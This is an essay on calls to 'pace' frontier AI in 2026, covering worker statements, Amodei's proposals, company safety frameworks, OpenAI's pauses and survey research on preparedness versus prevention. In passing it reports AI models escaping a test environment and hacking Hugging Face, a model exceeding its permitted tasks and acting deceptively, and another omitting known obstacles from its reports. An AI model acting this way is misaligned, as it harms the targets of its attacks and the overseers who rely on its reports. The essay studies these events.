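On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks for something close to an off switch. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

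A first-day copy of the signatory list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By 2 August the total was 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison, 2026). By another count, made on the first evening using workforce sizes from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. These are small minorities, but many employees don't work on frontier models, and the proportion among senior researchers was much higher.

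The signatories write that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace, but they don't ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had talked to want the ability to slow down later, with somebody independent to check on everyone, rather than a pause.

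OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* collects comments from signatories, who disagreed widely about stopping. An OpenAI employee who posts as "viemccoy" opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought countries might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the statement concerns only the capacity to act, as Barnett and Scher had hoped.

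Nate Soares of MIRI went through the letter clause by clause. He called it progress, and decent by the standards of 2024, but still too timid. He objected most strongly to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he said "bakes in the assumption" that AI is a grand good thing needing a little extra care. This resembles the assumption objection, here applied to a document meant to make slowing down possible. He also thought that mentioning "security measures" would suggest to readers that ordinary techniques could deal with the problem, when he considers them useless against a superintelligence that is improving itself. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

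Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the compromise. He said that many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop", and that officials are more likely to take a first step if they don't have to accept the whole argument. The public would have learned more about the danger from Soares's version, while the published one showed that senior people at competing companies want a way to slow down. A campaign for a halt can use either, and Soares was "thankful for the effort" of coordinating the published statement.

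One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the letter would have any effect. The reader argued that letters from employees work when they put pressure on their own managers, but this one addressed a government that doesn't want to give international bodies control over military technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, called such statements extremely useful because officials need credible public support before they can act. In a letter on 4 September, members of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. They said government action was still necessary but probably couldn't keep up with AI, so they asked the companies to start without it.

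The word "pace" does not specify how much to slow down. The AI Futures Project uses it to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a certain level of ability. A halt is a very slow pace under that definition, but Amodei defines the word more narrowly.

### Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He became convinced that pacing was needed because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had hacked targets that nobody had asked them to touch. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet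 and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the access that employees have, so they could check training as well as finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

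Amodei says he didn't support a pause in 2023 because researchers would have had little to do with the time. The models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI would answer that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the first dangerous one. But Amodei's argument is only about using the time for alignment research, so it isn't a reason against spending 2023 finding chips and negotiating inspections. Governments that had done so would be able to slow down more quickly now.

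Amodei and MIRI also differ over China. MIRI's treaty starts with an agreement between the US and China, and MIRI accepts that America will give up its lead. Amodei makes that agreement the last step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China so that it can't overtake the US and its allies during a slowdown. MIRI wants export controls too, but mainly against countries that refuse to join the treaty. Keeping chips out of China might make a later halt easier to enforce, because there would be fewer chips to find. But it might also convince the Chinese government that pacing is a way for the US to stay ahead of China.

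The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto thought these refusals would probably defeat the plan.

The industry was more welcoming. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research itself is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities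 from the public. That would do little to address either of Amodei's reasons, because companies can use unreleased models to build better ones, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research system.

Pause advocates such as Miotti, who already thought a slowdown inadequate, have clear grounds to object that the plan would let companies keep building towards superintelligence. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, is more explicit. It calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but that promise would leave other companies free to continue.

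The same essay outlines a possible law that would go further than his first proposal. Besides risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had also begun to work with, the law would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, and some form of pacing for the whole frontier. A government that could enforce such limits would have built some of MIRI's off switch, whether or not it intended to stop AI development. It would know which companies were training what, and would have inspectors inside them. It would still know little about chips in other countries or in secret facilities at home.

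### Which preparedness work helps a slowdown

Preparedness covers many kinds of work, which relate to slowing down in different ways. The table sorts the main ones by that relation. The reasons listed are arguments about likely effects, and several items could belong in a different category if they were carried out differently.

| Item | Effect on a slowdown | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking agreements without exposing secrets | Helps | The US and China won't stop unless each can see that the other has |
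| Agreements to share power and benefits | Helps | A country that expects a share has less reason to race |
| An agreed trigger for a short pause | Helps | Leaders would decide in advance when to act |
| A coalition of AI researchers | Helps | Companies need them to build more capable models, so a refusal would slow the work |
| Safeguards against coups | Helps | They make it safer to give governments control of chips |
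| Company speed limits | Helps a little | Companies may abandon them when a careless rival catches up |
| Plans for job losses | Neutral | Existing AI would keep replacing workers during a halt |
| Research on AI welfare | Mostly neutral | Existing systems would keep running, though rules to protect them might slow new ones |
| Governance of space | Neutral | It mostly concerns what happens after superintelligence |
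| Defences against pathogens and cyberattacks | Might weaken the case | Officials may conclude that society can adapt |
| Tests of AI character | Might weaken the case | A good result may reassure people about later models too |
| Deals with misaligned AI systems | Might weaken the case | They make it look safer to keep developing systems nobody has aligned |
| Data centres in many democracies | Might make one harder | Inspectors would have more sites to monitor |
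| An earlier start to the intelligence explosion | Works against one now | It means faster development today |

Speed limits show why the first group still needs an off switch. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company should work out how fast it can safely improve its models and commit to going no faster. It makes an exception for a company that would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious competitor. If three companies adopt the policy and a fourth doesn't, the fourth can release the others from their promises by speeding up. The exception is understandable, but it means the limits would probably fail in a close race unless somebody could hold the fourth company back.

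Defences are the hardest item to classify. Scher and colleagues argue that even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have a dangerous head start. A minister who hears only about vaccines and secure software might never learn this. But work on defences can also provide a reason to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said after the Hugging Face attack that companies might have to pace AI development to allow "enough time for society to harden". People building defences can estimate how long they need. If they tell a minister that hospitals will take three years to secure their computers against an attack that may be possible in one, the minister has an argument for delay.

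## Company safety frameworks and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both published rules in 2023 for when to hold back their own models, and in 2026 both reached a point where following such rules required a sacrifice. These frameworks cover much less than Forethought's idea of preparedness, addressing only a few dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer systems or helping somebody make a biological weapon. But unlike philosophers and campaigners, the companies can stop the work themselves. Their record is therefore a limited test of whether preparing to manage a danger leads anyone to stop.

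### How a framework works

In a safety framework, a company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, lists the safeguards it must have once a model crosses that threshold, and promises not to go further without them. Similarly, a chemical plant might agree not to store more than ten tonnes of a poisonous gas until it has built a containment wall. The plant has to pause deliveries only if it reaches ten tonnes before the wall is finished.

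Anthropic called its rules the Responsible Scaling Policy and its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

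OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

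OpenAI can decide which safeguards are enough without outside approval. An internal group of its leaders makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

### The 2023 argument over whether such rules were a pause

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023, six months after the open letter that called for a pause. In October, *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) defended such policies. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and had earlier worked at MIRI, welcomed the pause campaigns because they built public support for regulation, but he thought they had no coherent policy to ask for. He argued that RSPs would give them one, since a company could build more capable models only after passing tests. He told critics that he had never thought RSPs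 were enough by themselves, and that getting good ones was an effective way to bring about a pause.

Habryka doubted that the conditions Anthropic had set would ever make it stop. Another critic feared that officials would think too highly of the policies, because supporters could present them as a kind of pause and then, when challenged, defend only the modest claim that they were a useful first step. This critic wanted companies to say which tests they would run and what they would do if a model failed one.

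Campaigners for a stop had a harsher complaint. They said many people in AI safety privately thought AGI research should already have stopped, but spoke up much more for the companies' policies than for a stop, and that this misled everyone else about what the community believed. This was the diversion objection, applied to company rules two years before Dai and Dickens raised similar worries about the wider preparedness agenda. The campaigners had encountered the problem in their own conversations, but nobody measured how much support they lost because of the policies.

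Defenders answered doubts about whether companies would stop by describing the frameworks as conditional pauses. A company that gets its safeguards ready early enough never has to stop. This is coherent, but it makes a framework hard to judge from outside. When a company continues development, outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards are ready or nobody is checking. The difference shows when a model develops dangerous capabilities before the safeguards are ready.

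### Anthropic drops its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on a published roadmap for safety work and on risk reports that outsiders can review. It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic promises to do by itself. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and be more open about its decisions.

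Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but it hadn't. An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports.

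People on both sides of the dispute accept much of this, since MacAskill and MIRI both expect rivals to catch up with anyone who stops alone. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause matters only when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Semafor quotes a board member who likened the old policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them, and the ropes would have done little good if he could have untied them then.

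Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post was willing to give Yudkowsky credit, but asked for a link to where he had said so in advance. Habryka's doubt, at least, dates from 2023.

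In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic argued that the old pledge had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, and that the decision ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. An early advocate of such policies replied that people should now expect less from his original argument. It had relied on governments turning the policies into law, which he considered extremely unlikely by 2026, so the new version relied on transparency. Another defender was "affirmatively excited" by the change and thought the old rules had perverse effects, but didn't believe either version could keep the risks low as a voluntary policy. Pause campaigners would agree with that last point.

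Governments have built on the frameworks. GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as laws that drew on them. But the Californian law, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework while letting them decide most of what goes in it, so the state cannot enforce a promise to pause that a company has deleted. Hubinger's route from company rules to law has therefore worked better than the early advocate feared, though it has done more to make companies publish plans than to make them pause.

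### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI still had its thresholds when its models began to cause trouble that summer. The table lists what the company stopped, and the last column compares each decision with its published framework, under which only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well.

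| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | How long | Trigger | Required under the framework? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use the internet | Resumed run by run over some weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | No, as OpenAI had rated no model Critical |
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The attack, and early results from the Astra model | Only for Astra |
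| 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | Resumed as each part met them | Astra might be Critical | Yes, if it was |
| Summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future Astra | Until 28 August | The attack, and early results from Astra | Yes, if it was Critical |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access | Unclear |
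| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | The model went beyond its instructions in tests | Perhaps |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the decision of 7 August to slow the release of its Astra model, a day after the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown, and suggests that this may be the first time a leading company has committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the government voluntarily.

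On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said the new security work had caused great cost and delay. It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release, less than four weeks after the company first said it couldn't rule that rating out.

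OpenAI's September pause covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and cut training off from the live internet. It announced the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for about three weeks anyone relying on its public statements could have thought the pause was still on. Earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those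 that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because it concerned one product and did not require any training to stop. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

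Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, 50 days after the shelving. Customers who had expected a new model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it was also the company's first release at the High level for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.1 had been criticized partly for how it reported its work to users. OpenAI's own tests found that the replacement was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This doesn't show that it was as bad as the model OpenAI held back, because the published comparison is with a different model. OpenAI both set and applied the standard that the replacement passed.

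### Whether the rules or the incidents did the work

On one reading, the frameworks gave the companies a reason to pause and terms in which to explain it. The best evidence is the Astra decision of 7 August. Astra had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was responding only to a test result and a rule it had written in advance. The rule also set out what the company had to do before continuing. OpenAI paused until it judged that it had met the standard, roughly as Hubinger had described in 2023.

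The other reading is that incidents forced the stops and the frameworks gave way to competition. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company had rated none of them Critical, so its published rules didn't require it to halt any training. It stopped anyway, and on 18 August it said it needed safeguards beyond the current framework. The September pause also began with an incident. Even the Astra decision came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, when the company could hardly have ignored a warning about cyberattacks. Nobody knows whether it would have acted on the same test result if the attack hadn't happened.

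The second reading fits more of the decisions made in 2026, but the companies' behaviour under competition was less uniform than it implies. Anthropic gave up its pledge in February, before the summer's incidents, and later slowed some of its work without it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report on an Axios investigation, says that Anthropic delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety and suspended some tests that gave its models internet access. So a company doesn't need a written promise to make a short stop. The promise would matter for a long stop when a competitor was about to overtake, a choice neither company has faced in public. OpenAI's two dated training pauses totalled 25 days, less than the one month MacAskill had proposed.

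The stops were also much smaller than what most pause advocates want. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky's ideal pause would cover general improvements in AI abilities, building more hardware for large training runs, and important advances in algorithms. It would end when people knew how to go a little further with negligible risk, and would start again before the next danger. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades paused or moving forward in small steps. During its August pause, OpenAI kept running smaller training experiments, and no company announced that it had stopped buying chips.

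Two companies are a very small sample, and most of what is known about their pauses comes from the companies themselves. Both had frameworks, so there is no similar company without one to compare them with. Their decisions can't show whether frameworks have made governments less willing to ban AGI, as campaigners complained in 2023. A minister might decide that no law is needed because OpenAI paused by itself, or might want a law because of its reasons for pausing. The pauses also provide little evidence about Forethought's agenda, because a company can follow its own safety rule by changing its plans, while a researcher who writes about coups has no training run to stop.

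By November OpenAI was describing these interruptions as its normal way of working. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company is "pacing" its models by pausing internal training or holding back releases when it needs more time, and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A few days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled. Exame reports that staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, but neither company had announced a general halt.

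A company that kept a model in the laboratory would satisfy a rule about releases, but Anthropic told Axios that doing so doesn't remove the risk, as the attack on Hugging Face had already shown.

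## Evidence from climate policy and survey experiments on whether preparation weakens prevention

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether AGI preparedness weakens support for a pause, and the company pauses of 2026 can't show whether preparing for a danger makes voters and governments less willing to prevent it. The best available evidence comes from climate research and a few studies of attitudes to AI that come close to the question. Climate researchers have argued for decades over whether planning to live with a warmer climate (adaptation) weakens the will to cut greenhouse gas emissions (mitigation), and whether research on cooling the planet artificially (geoengineering) does the same. Some of them have run experiments to find out.

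### The taboo on adaptation

Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) write in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a *Nature* commentary, that people in the climate policy discussions of the 1980s considered adaptation an important option. Environmentalists later came to see it as a distraction. An article in *The Economist*, quoted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, compares their attitude to the view that putting out a fire on the Titanic would be desirable, but that the main thing was to change course.

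Pielke (2005) argues in *Misdefining "climate change"* that the definition in the United Nations climate treaty, which covers only human-caused changes, created a bias against adaptation. Under that definition, it is hard to say how much of a sea wall counts as a response to climate change, since some of the storms would have happened anyway.

The *Nature* commentary argued that governments should take adaptation as seriously as cutting emissions. Inkstain's *Adaptation and Mitigation* (2007) points out that two of the commentary's writers, Gwyn Prins and Steve Rayner, said elsewhere that the two policies "must go hand in hand". The blog complained that critics kept forcing the discussion back into a choice between adaptation and cutting emissions, and one of those critics replied that the blog was doing this itself. Bensinger and MacAskill misread each other in much the same way.

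Al Gore, once a prominent opponent of adaptation, told *The Economist* that he "used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention" but had changed his mind because poor countries are vulnerable and need help. That would be a reason to fund adaptation even if it did weaken prevention, so his change of mind is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Advocates of a halt can also point out that the climate was already warming by 2007. No cut in emissions could have prevented all the damage, so countries needed sea walls whatever they decided about coal. The same isn't true of AGI, which doesn't exist yet. The parallel is closer for dangers that existing AI poses, such as agents that break into other companies' computers, because a halt wouldn't remove them.

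### What people do after hearing about geoengineering

MacAskill and Moorhouse compared preparation to buying home insurance, but insured people tend to take less care, a problem economists call "moral hazard". The owner of a house insured against fire, for example, may put off repairing the wiring. Critics of geoengineering fear that the public will treat it as insurance and lose interest in cutting emissions.

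In Germany, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) found the opposite. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, they told some of their more than 650 participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants would pay more to offset carbon emissions than participants who weren't told. Later researchers criticised the main analysis because it adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the information, which may have changed those answers.

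*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) reports a stricter test. In March 2022 the researchers recruited Americans for a study of current topics, without mentioning their interest in climate change, and kept the 2,284 who passed their checks. Everyone read a short text about abortion, another about gene editing, and a third about geoengineering and its risks, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism, depending on the participant. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then keep the money or give it to a charity.

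About 15.4% of the people who had read about geoengineering gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who had read about cutting emissions and 14.8% of those who had read about racism. Chance could explain these differences, as well as those in clicks on a climate petition and support for a carbon tax. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect on the chance of donating is smaller than five percentage points, but when only 15% of people give, five points is a third of the donors. Their figures justify a tighter limit, a fall of just under three points, but even that would be a loss of nearly one donor in five, which a pause campaign would notice.

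How much reading about geoengineering weakens support for cutting emissions can depend on how researchers describe it. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also discuss an experiment by Raimi and colleagues (2019), in which Americans who read about geoengineering became less supportive of cutting emissions. The drop was clearest after a very optimistic text, which suggested that people wouldn't have to do much more about emissions. The description also mattered in the largest study, Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, which reached about 340,000 people on Facebook. Mentioning geoengineering made people neither more nor less willing to support a large American environmental group, except when the messenger or the message was extreme.

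A survey experiment on 2,509 Americans in April 2024 suggests why balanced descriptions do so little harm. One group read about spraying particles, another about cutting emissions, a third about both, and a fourth about neither. Support for cutting emissions barely differed between the groups. But people who had read about spraying became less confident that technology alone could solve the problem, and more worried that the world would otherwise end up using untested and harmful methods. That worry rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile.

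Much of the preparedness literature probably affects readers in the same way. Someone who learns that researchers are drafting rules for insect-sized lethal drones is unlikely to feel reassured about AGI. An article with the message that AI will cure most diseases while experts handle the side effects would be closer to the optimistic text in the experiment by Raimi and colleagues, and campaigners would have better grounds to complain about it.

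Plans for job losses resemble adaptation more than geoengineering, because they address the effects of AI and not its development. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) studied adaptation in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* They gave people a news article that described an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment didn't reproduce this gain, but neither experiment produced evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions.

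### What leaders expect the public to do

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (2022), Andrews, Delton and Kline studied leaders as well as the public, using a climate disaster game. One player was a policymaker who decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others were citizens who decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to contribute less, so they held the technology back, although everyone would have been better off with it.

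People on either side of the AI dispute could make the same mistake. A campaigner might keep quiet about AI welfare for fear of weakening support for a halt, and an advocate of preparedness might leave out a ban for fear of putting donors off. If their audiences would have supported both, these omissions gained them nothing. However, the game had simple rules and small groups, and none of its players was trying to sell the technology.

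In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Wagner says that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. An essay on his website, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, calls the crowding out of emissions cuts "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will use geoengineering as another reason to do too little. The equivalent for AI would be a company lobbyist telling a minister that a ban is unnecessary because experts are already preparing for AGI. This might persuade the minister without any change in opinion polls.

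### Whether worries about AI compete

Critics of AI safety make a similar objection, that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with 10,800 participants in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showing people headlines about AI, some of them apocalyptic, and measuring their concern about various dangers. According to the University of Zurich (2025), people remained aware of present threats even after reading the apocalyptic warnings. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false.

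This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, but pause advocates fear the reverse effect, in which attention to familiar problems reduces concern about an unfamiliar one. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator won't forget it after reading a headline about extinction, but concern about superintelligence is newer and may be easier to displace. People can also worry about two dangers and still support a law against only one.

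Laws do compete for support when voters have to choose between them. For its report *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. The ban in the survey was really a pause, because it would have stopped companies from building systems more powerful than today's only until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
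| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI falls to a third of its former level once standards are offered as an option. The AI Policy Institute interprets this to mean that voters were mainly rejecting the unregulated option. Voters need not have changed their minds, since anyone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no rules, would give these answers. Still, a campaigner for a ban would much rather have Parliament choose between a ban and no rules than between a ban and a compromise such as standards.

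The standards in the poll are also quite different from most of the preparedness agenda. They would have required companies to prevent their models from escaping human control, which was much of the ban's purpose. A treaty on sharing the benefits of AI or a retraining scheme for accountants would not require this, so it is a weaker substitute for a ban and would probably lead fewer people to stop supporting one.

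Reassurance has a more direct effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising the use of AI. As with geoengineering, telling people that the technology would help weakened their support for prevention.

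Another experiment, run in several countries, tested competing political messages about AI and jobs. The messages moved people's policy views in the intended direction but made them less likely to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. This suggests that talking about unemployment, as both pause campaigners and advocates of preparedness do, may not help recruit people for a ban.

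Other message tests are more encouraging. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that, in tests on 1,063 people, messages about harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health raised concern about AI more than stories of extinction did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August. One story won support for safety guardrails among both conservative and liberal men and women. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would agree, and guardrails are a much weaker measure than a halt. But an argument for restricting AI can evidently open with the subjects on the preparedness agenda.

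### Belief that AGI is inevitable

If preparedness papers make AGI seem inevitable, they could weaken resistance to it. Many Americans seem to expect AGI and still want its development paused. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, a majority thought that superhuman AI would be built, yet just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe. In a Verasight poll, *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause and 16% opposed one.

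Belief in inevitability could still be reducing support for a pause. Suppose 60% of people think AGI is inevitable, and 60% of them want a pause, compared with 75% of everyone else. Overall support would then be 66%, about what the polls found, but it might have been 75% if nobody had thought AGI inevitable. The published totals can't rule this out.

The closest experiment varied when AI would arrive, not whether it would. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that put transformative AI anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income. This suggests that forecasts alone don't change opinion much. It provides little evidence about a pause,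 because those policies would help people cope with AI, not stop it.

Two other studies give campaigners more reason to worry. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, interpret their work with German pupils aged 15 to 18 as showing "AI resignation", in which some young people experience AI as an overpowering and seemingly inevitable force and feel less able to influence the future. The study is qualitative, so it can show that the feeling exists but not how common it is or whether a forecast would produce it. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that people who see AI as destroying jobs are less engaged in politics, including decisions about technology. But people who already distrusted politics may be quicker to expect AI to destroy jobs, which would produce the same pattern.

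### What attitudes can't show about careers and grants

The experiments on worry don't address the version of the diversion objection that concerns staff and money. A person can worry about both extinction and unemployment, but can't work full-time for both ControlAI and an institute that studies unemployment. Grants also compete when a funder's budget is fixed, though less so while giving within effective altruism is growing.

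Ten-minute experiments also can't reproduce Dai's mechanism, in which experts come to depend on having solutions, because it would take years and affect a few dozen people who advise ministers. Researchers could still look for it by asking the same preparedness specialists every year whether society can solve their problem within ten years and whether they would support a pause. If Dai is right, their confidence should rise with seniority faster than their results justify, and their support for a pause should fall.

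### How to test the diversion objection directly

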